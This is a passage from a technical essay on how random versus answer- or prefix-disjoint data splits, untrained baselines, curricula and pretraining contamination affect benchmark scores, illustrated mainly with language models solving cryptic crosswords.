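| DeepSpin, inflection | 90% | 76% | 14 | 84% | 2.4 |

Which model dropped the most depends on the measure. T5-Large lost the most points, T5-base kept the smallest share of its score, and DeepSpin's errors grew by the largest factor. Dividing the random-split score by the disjoint-split score gives a ratio of 15 for T5-base. This ratio is the reciprocal of the share kept, so it ranks models in the same order.

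The drop in points shows how many test items are affected. T5-Large, for example, solved 48 fewer of every 100 clues on the stricter split. But a weak model has few points to lose. LLaMA2-7B lost 6.9 points with one prompt and 9.6 with the other because the second prompt raised both of its scores by about 40%, yet it kept 7% of its score with either prompt. The share kept is therefore better for comparing models of different strength or for discounting a published score. For a system that is nearly always right, the error factor is more useful, since users will mostly notice the mistakes.

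### What else a disjoint split changes

None of these measures shows why a score fell. One possible reason is that the test items became harder, since a rule that moves whole groups of answers could by chance leave the more difficult clues in the test set.

A disjoint split also changes the training set. It withholds whole groups of answers, so the model trains on a narrower range of them. In inflection, Payne and Kodner estimated that training on fewer lemmas added about 5 points to the transformer's drop.

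A third change affects the answers a model tends to write. T5 writes an answer in pieces of one or more letters. At each step, it gives every possible piece a score and turns the scores into probabilities. Training then pushes the scores up or down:

push on the right piece = 1 − p

push on any other piece = −p

Here p is the probability that the model currently gives the piece. If no training answer begins with AB, training only pushes down the pieces that could start such an answer in that position. After tens of thousands of clues, the model has learned not to begin with AB. Its score on a prefix-disjoint test set could then fall even if it had recalled no clues on the random split. An answer-disjoint split should have a milder effect because the model still trains on most beginnings, though it also learns to favour the particular answers in its training set.

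### Solvers with no training set

An untrained baseline is a solver that learns nothing from the training set, so its score changes only if the test items become easier or harder. Rozner and colleagues ran two on the Guardian clues: Deits's rule-based solver and the program that looks up words in WordNet. *Are LLMs Good Cryptic Crossword Solvers?* adds two language models that saw only a few solved clues in their prompts:

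| | Random | Prefix-disjoint |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet program | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Rule-based solver | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| Mistral-7B, ten examples | 4.4% | 4.6% |
| ChatGPT, three examples | 8.9% | 9.5% |
| T5-base, fine-tuned | 16.3% | 1.1% |

The two ChatGPT scores come from different prompts, so the small difference between them means little. For the rule-based solver, chance alone would produce a difference of about 0.2 points between test sets of this size, or somewhat more because related clues come in groups.

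The baselines also cover different parts of a clue. The rule-based solver works through the wordplay, while the WordNet program looks only for the definition. If the prefix-disjoint test set had trickier wordplay or more obscure definitions, at least one baseline should have done worse.

A steady score is informative only if the solver is sensitive to difficulty. Efrat and colleagues' Cryptonite test set can be used to check this, because it includes 2,081 clues from a *Times* series for beginners. The rule-based solver got 13.5% of these right, compared with 5.8% of the ordinary *Times* clues from the same period. T5-Large, fine-tuned on the answer-disjoint split, got 12.8% and 3.4%. Harder clues therefore cut the solver's score by a factor of 2.3 and T5's by a factor of 3.8.

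These factors give a rough idea of what should have happened to the solver if difficulty had caused T5-Large's fall from 56.2% to 7.6%, a factor of 7.4:

ln 2.3 / ln 3.8 ≈ 0.64

7.4^0.64 ≈ 3.6

If harder clues had caused T5's drop, the solver's score should have fallen by a factor of 3.6, from 8.4% to about 2.4%. It was 8.6% on the answer-disjoint split, so harder clues can explain very little of T5's drop.

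Where an untrained baseline does lose points, one can subtract its drop from the trained model's, much as in the estimate for the speech model FlexiSLM. The subtraction assumes that harder items lower every model's score by the same number of points, but the beginners' clues show that this is not quite true. It also does not rule out the other two explanations, because an untrained solver has no training set that could lose variety and does not acquire output habits.

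### How training answers crowd out new ones

There is good evidence that fine-tuning narrows what a model writes. For example, it lowered Mistral's score on the prefix-disjoint test clues from 4.6% to 1.2%. If Mistral's score had dropped between the two splits only because it could no longer recall answers, fine-tuning should not have made it worse than before.

Wang, Liu and Zhang (2021), in *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?*, looked directly at the answers that BART gave after fine-tuning on factual questions. On WebQuestions, 59.3% of the correct answers also occurred in training, but 88.5% of BART's answers did. The full count was:

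| BART's answer to a WebQuestions test question | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Occurs among the training answers | 604 | 1,189 |
| Does not occur there | 5 | 228 |

About 825 of these 2,026 questions had a correct answer that was not in the training set. BART gave only 233 new answers, so even if all of them were for those 825 questions, it answered at least 592 of the 825 (72%) with an answer from its training set, which could not be right. The five new answers that were correct all combined words from the training answers with words from the question.

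A preference for familiar answers is only part of the problem. BART also usually lacked the knowledge to give a correct new answer. On questions from SQuAD, a dataset with little overlap, about 60% of its answers (roughly 3,550) were new, and only six of those were correct.

Wang and colleagues then tried to supply the knowledge by training BART to restore words blanked out of the Wikipedia passages that contained the answers. With 20 passages, it restored 87% of the blanks that mattered for the questions, but with 6,020 it restored only 4%. Even when there were few enough passages for BART to retain most of the facts, it failed on most of the questions about them. Fine-tuning on questions could also damage the facts it had stored. BART's score of 0.8% on the questions that Lewis and colleagues classed as having no overlap may therefore reflect facts it never stored, facts it could not retrieve,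 and a tendency to give training answers.

### Unscrambling and copying

Unscrambling letters needs far less knowledge than answering a factual question. Rozner and colleagues gave T5 the scrambled letters of a word and had it write the word, such as LEMON for "nolme". T5 got 63.8% right on a random split but only 3.7% on a disjoint one.

A procedure for rearranging letters would work about as well on one familiar English word as on another. T5 evidently had not learned such a procedure, and had probably learned to connect jumbled letters with words it had been trained to output. T5 receives text in pieces rather than single letters, and Efrat and colleagues point out that this may hide information that a clue depends on. But T5 had the same disadvantage on the random split, where it still solved nearly two-thirds of the items.

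Fine-tuning could also have caused the drop by teaching T5 to avoid words outside its training set. T5 would then fail to write those words however well it could unscramble. To test this, Rozner and colleagues had T5 copy unseen words instead of unscrambling them. It did so with 100% accuracy, so it could write words that were not in its training set.

This rules out an absolute ban on new outputs, but a strong preference could survive the test. Suppose that fine-tuning has divided the odds of any answer beginning with LE by 100. The odds that the model writes LEMON are then:

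odds after the penalty = odds from the input / 100

When the task is to copy LEMON from the input, the input might favour LEMON by a million to one. The penalty reduces this to ten thousand to one, and the model still copies the word correctly every time. A cryptic clue gives much weaker evidence. If it favours LEMON by five to one, the penalty makes the odds twenty to one against.

A model trained to copy also has little to gain from learning which words are common, because it can get every example right by following the input. A model trained on cryptic clues often cannot work out the answer, so it gains more from learning which answers are likely. Perfect copying by the first model is therefore weak evidence about the habits the second one learns.

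A better test would compare the right answer only with other held-out answers of the same length. For example, the model would have to rank LEMON above LEASH and LEAPT, and a penalty on LE would apply to all three. If the model ranked the right answer first much more often than chance, it had drawn information from the clue that its ordinary output did not show.

Sadallah and colleagues ran an experiment that gives a partial answer for Mistral. They fine-tuned it on the prefix-disjoint split with a prompt that showed the answer as a row of asterisks, then replaced some of the asterisks with the correct letters, as if from crossing words in a grid:

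| Letters shown | Accuracy | Answers of the wrong length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 82% |
| 20% | 5.1% | 70% |
| 70% | 27.0% | 35% |

With 70% of the letters in place, both of the first two are visible for about half the clues. Even if all of Mistral's correct answers came from that half, it would have solved only about 55% of those clues, although the unfamiliar beginning and most of the remaining letters were already filled in. Many crossword solvers could complete L\*MO\* without reading the clue. Mistral's trouble with letters and lengths must therefore account for many of its failures, whatever its output habits. Without a matching experiment on the random split, we can't tell how much of this trouble is specific to new answers.

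### Teaching definitions and unscrambling first

If T5 fails on new answers because it lacks the component skills, teaching those skills separately should help. Rozner and colleagues used a curriculum, meaning that they trained T5 on easier tasks before cryptic clues. They started with plain definition clues from American crosswords, mixed with versions of the same clues that also contained the answer's letters scrambled, such as "sour yellow fruit nolme (5)" for LEMON. The scrambled letters came before the definition in about half of these versions and after it in the rest.

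The curriculum changed T5-Large's scores on Cryptonite as follows:

| | Random | Answer-disjoint | Prefix-disjoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptic clues only | 53.2% | 10.9% | 4.9% |
| Curriculum first | 52.1% | 19.9% | 12.8% |
| Change in points | −1.1 | +9.0 | +7.9 |

The curriculum appears to be of little use on the random split, but it nearly doubles the score on one disjoint split and more than doubles it on the other. It takes T5-Large from barely beating the rule-based solver on answer-disjoint clues to solving more than twice as many.

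The random split could hardly have shown this gain. At most 17% of its test clues have an answer that does not occur in training. Even if the curriculum raised T5's accuracy on those clues by the full 9 points, the overall score would rise by only:

0.17 × 9.0 ≈ 1.5 points

A slight loss on the other 83% would cancel that. T5-Large already solved more than half of the clues with familiar answers, and getting better at definitions and anagrams evidently helped it little with those clues.

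On the Guardian set, by contrast, the curriculum helped T5-base on both kinds of split. Its random-split score rose by 5.5 points to 21.8%, and its prefix-disjoint score rose by 5.4 points to 6.5%. T5-base had solved only 20% to 25% of the clues with familiar answers, so it had more room to improve on them. A random split can therefore reveal an improvement, but it is likely to hide one when a model already recalls most of what it can.

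These results also show that the drop can stay almost the same when a model gets better at new answers. With the curriculum, T5-base solved almost six times as many clues on the disjoint split and kept 30% of its random-split score, up from 7%, but its drop only changed from 15.2 points to 15.3. The disjoint score is therefore more useful than the drop for judging how well a model handles new answers.

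### Answers that return through the extra data

A serious objection to the curriculum results is that T5 may solve some test clues by recall, which the disjoint split is meant to prevent. The American crosswords contain about 250,000 different answers, more than four times as many as the Guardian set, so they must include many of the answers that the split keeps out of the cryptic training clues. If LEMON is in the test set, T5 may still have learned "sour yellow fruit" as a clue for it during the curriculum. Every cryptic clue contains a definition, so the test clue may include a similar phrase, and T5 could then recall the answer.

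Rozner and colleagues offer another explanation for the gain. Training on the American clues may make T5 more likely to produce answers that are missing from the cryptic training set, which would counteract the output habit. The gain could reflect better skills, recalled definitions or a wider range of outputs, and probably reflects some of each.

Comparing the two disjoint splits does not settle whether the main benefit is to restore missing outputs, because the result depends on how the gain is measured. If that were the main benefit, the prefix-disjoint split should gain more, because it withholds whole beginnings. It gained slightly less in points (7.9 against 9.0) but more as a ratio (2.6 against 1.8).

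Whether recalled definitions count as leakage depends on what the benchmark should test. A person who learns from an American puzzle that "sour yellow fruit" means LEMON has legitimately improved their vocabulary, but that knowledge is a shortcut on a test of wordplay. A cleaner experiment would remove every American clue whose answer, or an inflected form of it, is in the test set, and then repeat the training. Any remaining gain could not come from recalling American clues for those answers.

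Hartill, Bensemann and colleagues (2023), in *Do Smaller Language Models Answer Contextualised Questions Through Memorisation Or Generalisation?*, applied a control of this kind to reading questions. They fine-tuned BART on a collection of question-answering datasets, and then trained a second version that also had two sets of artificial exercises in comparing and calculating with numbers. They tested both on datasets from which neither had trained. To remove test questions that a model might answer from memory, they scored how similar each one was to every training question:

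similarity = 100 × (similarity of the questions + similarity of the answers) / 2

The researchers measured the similarity of two texts with a cosine, as Elangovan and colleagues did, but computed it from a neural network's output instead of word counts, so their measure can detect paraphrases that share few words. They kept only test questions whose similarity to every training question was 60 or lower, a threshold they chose by inspecting the closest pairs. They then removed any question whose answer shared a word with the answer to the most similar training question. This left 652 of 3,277 questions in DROP, a dataset of questions that require simple arithmetic or comparison, and 197 of 1,688 in ROPES, which asks readers to apply a described cause and effect to a new situation.

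| | All: without exercises | All: with exercises | Dissimilar only: without | Dissimilar only: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 40.2 | 46.5 | 41.7 | 45.5 |
| ROPES | 41.2 | 51.9 | 41.9 | 52.6 |
| NewsQA | 57.3 | 56.6 | 53.4 | 51.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 55.6 | 55.4 | 60.7 | 61.0 |

The gain on ROPES was 10.7 points both overall and on the dissimilar questions. On DROP, the gain was 6.3 points overall and 3.8 on the dissimilar questions, which was still statistically significant. Scores on the other two datasets, to which the exercises had no obvious relevance, did not change significantly. We would expect this pattern if BART had learned something general about comparing quantities.

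The table also shows why it helps to compare two models on the same questions. On CommonsenseQA, the first model did 5 points better on the dissimilar questions than on all the questions. A likely reason is that the dissimilar questions are easier. Treating the difference as a measure of memorisation would instead imply that similar training questions had hurt the model, which is less likely. Hartill and colleagues compare the two models on identical questions, so a difference in difficulty does not affect the gain.

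Hartill and colleagues' filter checks the answer only against the most similar training question, so the same answer may occur elsewhere in training. They could not exclude every such answer without losing too many questions. The same problem would arise with the American clues, because few cryptic clues would have answers missing from a list of 250,000, and those few would probably be obscure. It would therefore be better to remove the shared answers from the extra training data than from the test.

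### Changing the letters in a clue

One can also test for understanding without splitting the data differently, by altering a clue that the model may have solved. Rozner and colleagues did this with anagrams of first names. The anagram clue for BERT is of this type, and it can change in two ways:

| Version | Does BERT still fit the wordplay? |
|---|---|
| Confused, **Bret** makes a language model (4) | yes |
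| Confused, **Tbre** makes a language model (4) | yes |
| Confused, **Liam** makes a language model (4) | no |

The second version should make no difference to a solver that unscrambles the letters, because an anagram can start from any order. The third version leaves that solver without a valid answer. A solver that ignores the wordplay and recalls BERT from "a language model" should give the same answer to all three.

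T5 gave the original answer to 33.3% of the unaltered clues, 25.2% of those with the letters rescrambled and 7.0% of those with another name. It therefore used the letters to some extent, since it usually stopped giving the original answer when they no longer fitted. Unfamiliar wording cannot explain this, because a string such as "Tbre" is stranger than "Liam" but lowered the rate much less.

The test used only 27 clues from the development set, each with ten rescrambled versions and ten versions with another name. T5 solved 9 of the 27 original clues (33.3%), 68 of the 270 rescrambled versions (25.2%) and 19 of the 270 versions with another name (7.0%). With so few clues, the fall from 33.3% to 25.2% could easily be chance, but the fall to 7.0% is harder to attribute to chance. If all the correct answers to altered clues came from the nine clues T5 had originally solved, it solved 76% of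 the rescrambled versions of those nine and 21% of their versions with another name.

Comparing splits does not reveal this kind of partial skill. Suppose a model recalls a few possible answers from the definition and then uses the letters to choose among them. It will do well when training has made the right answer familiar, but a new answer may never come up as a candidate. Its score will therefore drop sharply on a disjoint split, just like that of a model that never looks at the letters. The altered clues distinguish the two models, because only the one that checks the letters will reject an answer that no longer fits them.

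T5's results on altered clues do not show that it could build an unfamiliar answer from its letters, and its 3.7% on unscrambling suggests that it mostly could not. Checking whether BERT uses the letters of "Bret" is easier than finding the right order among the 24 possible orders, and a nine-letter word with no repeated letters has 362,880.

### The strongest conclusion from each pattern

| Result | Strongest conclusion |
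|---|---|
| The trained model's score drops, but untrained baselines stay level | The model relied on something in the random training set that the disjoint one lacks. This may be similar items, variety or practice with certain outputs. |
| The untrained baselines drop too | Harder test items explain part of the drop, and only the rest can come from training. |
| Fine-tuning lowers the score on the disjoint test set | Fine-tuning did some of the damage, so the disjoint score understates what the model could do. |
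| New training raises the disjoint score but not the random one | The model copes better with held-out items. To credit a new skill, one must also check that the extra data does not contain their answers. |
| The model abandons an answer when the wordplay stops fitting | The model uses the wordplay, though it may still need to know the answer from training. |
| Neither the trained model nor the baselines drop | The model did not benefit from sharing this grouping key with the training set. It may still have recalled items that are related in some other way. |

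T5's results on Cryptonite support a more specific conclusion than the first row does. Its accuracy fell by 48 points in total, and 42 of those were lost on the answer-disjoint split, where the training data still included nearly every answer's beginning. On the random split, its accuracy also rose with the number of training clues for an answer. Recall of answers, helped by similar clues, is by far the most likely cause of the 42-point drop. The cause of the other 6 points, lost on the prefix-disjoint split, is much less certain, because either related words or beginnings missing from the training data could explain them.

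## Which split predicts scores on new data

T5-Large solves 56% of Cryptonite's test clues on the random split and 8% on the answer-disjoint one. The split whose test clues most resemble those in next month's newspapers best predicts how many of the new clues the model would solve. Knowing why the score dropped does not provide that prediction, because a correct answer counts even if the model recalled it from training.

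### Repeats in real use

Most answers in new crosswords have appeared in earlier ones. In *Cruciform*, Radev, Zhang and colleagues (2016) describe a solver for American crosswords with a database of about six million clues collected by March 2014. The database contained 84.8% of the answers in *New York Times* puzzles from June 2015, but only 38.6% of the clues and 28.2% of the clue–answer pairs. The share of familiar answers fell from 91% on Mondays, when the puzzles are easiest, to 76% on Saturdays, when they are hardest.

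An answer-disjoint split lowers that share to zero, so its score would badly understate how well a model does on such puzzles. The repetition is also unlikely to stop, because short words made of common letters fit easily into a grid. Benett, Fehr and colleagues (2026), in *Puzzles, People, and Publications*, analysed 2.4 million clue–answer pairs from the same newspaper and found that the most frequent answers were words of this kind, such as ERA, AREA and ALOE. The rate of repetition still depends on who edits the puzzles. Eugene Maleska, the newspaper's third crossword editor, published markedly fewer never-before-seen answers than the editors before and after him.

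Human solvers benefit from this repetition too. In *Crossword expertise as recognitional decision making*, Thanasuan and Mueller (2014) built a computer model of how people solve American crosswords and compared it with 14 tournament players and 21 students. The model used only the associations of words and letters with answers in a database of over four million clues. When it could retrieve answers fluently, it solved 70–90% of the clues, far more than a typical novice. This shows that recall is enough for good play, but not that experts rely on it as much as the model does. Cryptic clues should reward recall less, since their wordplay gives solvers a second way to find the answer.

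Search engines also receive repeated requests. In *Evaluating Interpolation and Extrapolation Performance of Neural Retrieval Models*, Zhan, Xie and colleagues (2022) examined 100 test queries from Bing's search log. Annotators found a training query with the same intent for 34 of them and one with a similar intent for another 19. If users keep asking the same things, a system that remembers good results serves them well. Elangovan and colleagues also accept that memorising is not necessarily a disadvantage for a model with enough varied training data.

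### Other sources and later years

The main argument against random splits is that new data may differ from the whole collection, not just from the training set. A random split puts items from the same newspaper, year and even article in both sets. Gorman and Bedrick (2019) give an example from the *Wall Street Journal* in *We need to talk about standard splits*. Under the usual fixed split of its articles, "asbestos" occurs 15 times in one training article and only once in the test set. Shuffling the sentences would probably put the word in both sets several times.

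Gorman and Bedrick recommended random splits for comparing systems. They retrained six taggers, programs that label words as nouns, verbs and other parts of speech, on 20 random splits. The Stanford tagger was significantly better than the LAPOS tagger on the fixed split, but on only one of the random splits. Researchers who had competed on one fixed test set for years could easily have mistaken gains specific to that set for general progress.

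Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) replied in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* that drawing more random splits from one collection does not show how well a system does on data from outside it. They compared random, heuristic and adversarial splits on seven English tasks. The heuristic split put the longest sentences, about 10% of the data, in the test set. The adversarial split was meant to make the training and test sets as different as possible. Finding the most different sets exactly would take too long, so they picked an item at random and used its nearest neighbours as the test set.

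They then scored the systems on new samples of the kind a user would expect them to handle, such as text from another news agency or headlines from a later year. Most figures in the table give the share of a simple baseline's errors that the system avoids:

error reduction = (system's score − baseline's score) / (1 − baseline's score)

For translation quality, the system predicts how much editing a translation needs. The figure is the size of its error, so lower is better.

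| Task | Random | Heuristic | Adversarial | New sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Which word a sentence contains | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Whether two words have swapped places | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Writing headlines | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Predicting emojis | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
| Classifying news | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |
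| Translation quality (error) | 0.626 | 0.621 | 0.711 | 0.767 |

The random split overestimated performance on new samples for all seven tasks. The adversarial split gave the closest estimate on four tasks, the heuristic split on two and the random split on one. The average squared difference between the estimated score and the score on new samples was 0.030 for random splits, 0.015 for heuristic splits and 0.011 for adversarial splits. Even the adversarial split overestimated performance on four tasks.

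About 87% of the random split's squared error comes from the two tasks about the words in a sentence. On the other five tasks, the average squared error is 0.005 for random splits, 0.009 for heuristic splits and 0.004 for adversarial splits. The evidence that random splits overestimate a system's scores on new data is therefore stronger than the evidence that another split predicts them much better.

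Time accounts for some of the difference. Søgaard and colleagues trained one headline-writing model on articles from 1994–1998 and another on articles from 1999–2003, then tested both on 2004. On a measure of shared word pairs, the first scored 0.161 and the second 0.208, while copying the article's first sentence scored 0.110. One small cause of the gap between the models was that newspapers had increasingly dropped the full stops from "U.S.". A third model, trained on a random half of all ten years, scored 0.205, so mixing the years hid almost all of the loss from training on older articles.

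A misleading estimate can also lead researchers to choose the worse system. Removing the last layer of the part-of-speech tagger lowered its score from 0.962 to 0.952 on random splits but raised it from 0.927 to 0.930 on the new sample. The differences are small, but a researcher using random splits would have kept a layer that slightly lowered the score on new text.

### Segmenting words in 19 languages

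A later study, *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability* (Liu and Dorr, 2024), reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It tested models that divide words into meaningful parts, such as "avocados" into "avocado" and "s", in 19 languages from ten families. After removing repeated words, Liu and Dorr set aside between 10% and 50% of each language's words as a new sample, ten times for each size. They split the remaining words 9:1 into training and evaluation sets, three times at random and three times adversarially.

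They also chose the new samples in two ways, either at random or to be as different as possible from the remaining words. The four models were a conditional random field (CRF), which labels each letter by its position in a word part, an LSTM and two sizes of transformer. Each cell below gives the average F1 on the evaluation sets, followed by the average on the new samples:

| Model | Random split, random new sample | Adversarial split, random new sample | Random split, different new sample | Adversarial split, different new sample |
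|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRF | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0.76 → 0.79 | 0.80 → 0.65 | 0.67 → 0.59 |
| Small transformer | 0.68 → 0.68 | 0.59 → 0.67 | 0.69 → 0.52 | 0.55 → 0.46 |
| LSTM | 0.67 → 0.67 | 0.62 → 0.65 | 0.66 → 0.52 | 0.55 → 0.45 |
| Transformer | 0.56 → 0.56 | 0.48 → 0.54 | 0.55 → 0.41 | 0.44 → 0.37 |

With randomly chosen new samples, the random split predicted every model's average to two decimal places, while the adversarial split underestimated performance by 0.03 to 0.08. When the new words differed from the old ones, both splits overestimated performance, the adversarial split by an average of 0.09 and the random split by 0.15.

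The perfect match in the first column follows from the design. When the evaluation set and the new sample are both random draws from the same words, their scores should agree apart from sampling error. Søgaard and colleagues mostly took their new samples from other sources or later dates, so agreement was not guaranteed. The two studies are compatible because each split estimates performance on a different population. A random split estimates performance on more items from the same collection, and an adversarial split estimates it on items from an unfamiliar part of that collection. Neither population necessarily matches the one a user will encounter. *A Set of Rules for Model Validation* (2025) makes the general point that the risk of a misleading estimate grows as the test departs from the real application, and that the estimate is usually too high.

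Models trained on random splits also did slightly better on both kinds of new sample than models trained on disjoint splits. On the different words, the CRF scored 0.65 with a random split and 0.59 with a disjoint one, probably because the random training set covered the language more evenly. One can therefore use a disjoint split to estimate performance and still train the final model on all the data.

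Liu and Dorr also checked whether the four models ranked in the same order on the evaluation set and the new sample. With random new samples, the orders agreed in 91.5% of cases for random splits and 90.3% for adversarial ones. With different new samples, the figures were 78.7% and 75.8%. The advantage of random splits is small, and the ranking was partly easy to predict because the CRF led by a wide margin. Liu and Dorr also ignored swaps between the LSTM and the small transformer, and declined to draw the same conclusion for other tasks.

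For search engines, test queries unlike the training queries better predicted how models would rank on new data. Zhan and colleagues trained 24 models on queries similar to the test queries and another 24 on a training set without the most similar queries. They then tested all 48 on 14 collections from other sources. On nine of these, including medical articles and questions about Wikipedia, the second group's original test scores corresponded more closely to performance on the new collection. For articles on Covid, the rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.84 for the second group and 0.54 for the first. The other five collections gave weak, negative or contrary results. Most of those five defined a good result differently, for example as a counterargument to the query.

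### One score for each share of repeats

When the main difference between the test set and real use is how often answers repeat, a weighted average can correct for it. It is the same sum that divided up the question-answering scores, except that the weights now come from the expected use:

expected score = r × s + (1 − r) × u

Here r is the share of items in use whose answer occurred in training, s is the score on those items, and u is the score on the rest. An answer-disjoint split sets r to 0, while a random split sets it by how often answers repeat in the collection, which gives at least 83% for Cryptonite.

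Suppose model A solves 60% of clues with familiar answers and 10% of the others, while model B solves 40% and 25%:

| Share of repeats in use (r) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 25% |
| 20% | 20% | 28% |
| 43% | 31% | 31% |
| 60% | 40% | 34% |
| 85% | 52.5% | 37.8% |

The two models score the same when 10 + 50r = 25 + 15r, so r = 15/35, or about 43%. Model A is the better choice when r is higher, as for a newspaper that often reuses its answers, and model B is better when r is lower, as for one that mostly avoids reusing them.

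Real systems can swap ranks in the same way. Zhan and colleagues divided search queries into five clusters, trained retrieval systems on four and tested them on all five. Dense retrieval, which converts queries and passages into numbers separately and then compares them, put 84.8% of the relevant passages in its top 100 for the familiar clusters and 78.9% for the unfamiliar one. A slower system that processes the query and passage together scored 82.4% and 81.5%. By the formula, dense retrieval finds more relevant passages only if over 52% of queries come from familiar clusters.

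Lavertu and colleagues found a similar change in models that predict how strongly peptides (short chains of amino acids) act against microbes. On a random split, a neural network's predictions correlated with the measured values at 0.66, and a simple linear model's at 0.60. When the split kept similar peptides in the same set, both correlations fell to about 0.51, with the linear model slightly ahead.

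On Cryptonite, T5-Large scores between 56% and 66% on clues whose answers appeared in training (s) and about 8% on the rest (u). If 85% of the answers in new puzzles were familiar (r = 85%), as in the American puzzles of June 2015, its expected score would be between 49% and 57%, and the random split's 56% would be a much better forecast than the disjoint split's 8%. But British cryptics may repeat their answers less often. At r = 50%, the expected score would fall to between 32% and 37%.

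These forecasts assume that seen and unseen answers are as hard in new puzzles as in the tests. Unseen answers in a real puzzle tend to be rare, so for a forecast u should be measured on the unseen answers in a random test set, which are also rare. For T5-base on the Guardian set, the choice of test set hardly matters.

The formula also cannot correct for a new editor or a change in how setters write clues, either of which could alter s and u themselves. Testing on puzzles published after the training clues would capture some of these changes. *A Set of Rules for Model Validation* recommends separating the training and test data by the length of time the model will run without an update.

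### What to report with a score

Since r differs between users, a benchmark paper should give them what they need to choose their own. That means a score on the random split, a score on a disjoint split, and the overlap rate, which is the share of random test items whose grouping key also occurs in training. The overlap rate, q, lets a reader recover the score on familiar items:

s = (random-split score − (1 − q) × u) / q

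Without q, a random-split score of 56% could come from a model that solves 56% of familiar clues or from one that solves a much larger share but is tested on fewer of them. In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024) compare overlap figures to the confidence intervals that statisticians publish with their results. Only nine of the 30 developers they examined had released overlap figures or the training data needed to calculate them.

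The fourth thing to report is the score's uncertainty over groups, because a model tends to get clues with the same answer or the same first two letters right or wrong together. One way to estimate it is to draw whole groups from the test set at random, allowing repeats, until there are as many as the test set contains, and then recalculate the score. Repeating this perhaps a thousand times gives a spread of scores, which is the estimate of uncertainty. To compare two models, one scores both on the same drawn groups and records the difference each time.

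For T5-Large, such a report might look like this:

| Figure to report | T5-Large on Cryptonite |
|---|---|
| Random-split score | 56.2% |
| Answer-disjoint score | 7.6% |
| Overlap rate for answers | at least 83% |
| Standard error of the disjoint score | 0.16 to 0.39 points |

The lower standard error assumes that all 26,157 test clues are independent. The higher one assumes that every answer has the same number of clues and that the model gets either all or none of an answer's clues right, which leaves only 4,538 independent results. It could be higher still if some answers have more clues than others. A prefix-disjoint split has far fewer groups of clues, so its uncertainty could be several times as large.

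To measure how much the score depends on which groups ended up in training, researchers have to draw the split several times and retrain each time, as Kodner and colleagues did for inflection. Resampling one test set does not measure this dependence.

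## Models that have already read the web

The scores for T5 are informative because Rozner, Efrat and their colleagues knew which clues it had trained on. People now rarely fine-tune a model to solve crosswords. Instead, they prompt a general-purpose model with a clue and perhaps a few solved examples. The developer usually keeps that model's training data secret, and the data may contain both the training set and the test set of a benchmark.

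### A split without a training set

Without fine-tuning, ChatGPT scored 8.9% on the random Guardian test set and 9.5% on the prefix-disjoint one. Sadallah and colleagues also tested it without any solved examples in the prompt, and it scored 6.2% and 6.6%. The prompts differed, and the random-set scores come from only 35% of the data, but neither comparison shows a drop like T5's.

These results do not show that ChatGPT relies less on recall than T5 does. A disjoint split separates a test set from a particular training set, and ChatGPT did not train on that set for this experiment. For ChatGPT, the two test sets are two samples of Guardian clues. If its pretraining text included old Guardian puzzles, it probably included about the same share of each sample.

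Equal scores on two test sets are useful for checking that the sets are equally hard, but they don't show whether a model is recalling answers. Suppose a model has read half the clues in each set, and solves 15% of those and 3% of the others. Its weighted average is 9% on both sets. A model that has read none of the clues and solves 9% by working out the wordplay gets the same scores.

In *Language Models are Crossword Solvers*, Soumadeep Saha and three colleagues tested nine language models by prompting alone, so they treated the differences between the published splits as irrelevant. For their Cryptonite test, they even took 2,000 clues from the training set, which was harmless because they trained nothing. But they also compared GPT-4 Turbo's 18.7% on the prefix-disjoint Guardian clues with T5's 1.1% on the same split. GPT-4 Turbo may have seen the test clues in its training data, while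 T5's fine-tuning excluded them, so the comparison does not show how much better GPT-4 Turbo handles new answers.

T5 was also pretrained on web text, some of which may have included crosswords. This does not invalidate the comparison between its splits, because fine-tuning started from the same pretrained weights each time. However, earlier exposure to crosswords could raise both scores and make the drop between them smaller. If T5 had already learned a ROSETTE clue from the web, for example, another one in the fine-tuning data would add less.

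### How far contamination can raise a score

Contamination occurs when pretraining text contains test items. Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) deliberately created an extreme case in *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*. They fine-tuned small language models on the test questions and answers from HELM-lite, a suite of ten public tests with a leaderboard.

A version of BART with 69 million weights scored 89.7% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, after training on the MMLU test set. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model on the leaderboard in May 2025, scored 80.9%. The small model scored below 3% on each of the nine other benchmarks in the study. When trained on nine of the ten test sets, it again beat the top leaderboard scores on those nine but scored only 6.8% on the tenth.

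The failures are partly due to format. OpenBookQA is a multiple-choice test with four options, so guessing would earn about 25%. Three versions of BART trained on the other nine tests all scored 0.0% on it. They evidently were not choosing among the options, so these zeros do not measure what the models knew about the questions.

This experiment also used far more repetition than ordinary contamination would involve. The researchers raised the number of passes through the test set to 50 for this version of BART, until it had clearly memorised the items. A crossword clue might occur only a few times in a large pretraining run. The result shows that a high score can come entirely from contamination. Measuring how much contamination contributes to a particular score requires test items that the model cannot have read.

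### Clues from after the cutoff

The usual solution is to use items that appeared after the model's training cutoff, the date after which no text entered its training data. A clue that a newspaper first printed in June cannot be in text that a developer collected in April. Saha and colleagues copied 200 cryptic clues from Guardian puzzles that appeared after 20 May 2024, later than the cutoffs of all the models they tested. They collected another 242 from Lovatts Puzzles and the *Daily Mail*, and compared three models on both sets with a sample of 2,000 old Guardian clues:

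| Model | Old Guardian clues | New Guardian clues | New Lovatts clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 6.4% | 5.5% | 26.0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 10.8% | 12.5% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.7% | 18.5% | 61.6% |

The two Guardian columns are almost the same, and Claude did slightly better on the new clues. Such a comparison has to keep the source the same. The Lovatts clues are much easier, as their column shows, and that difference would hide any effect of the date.

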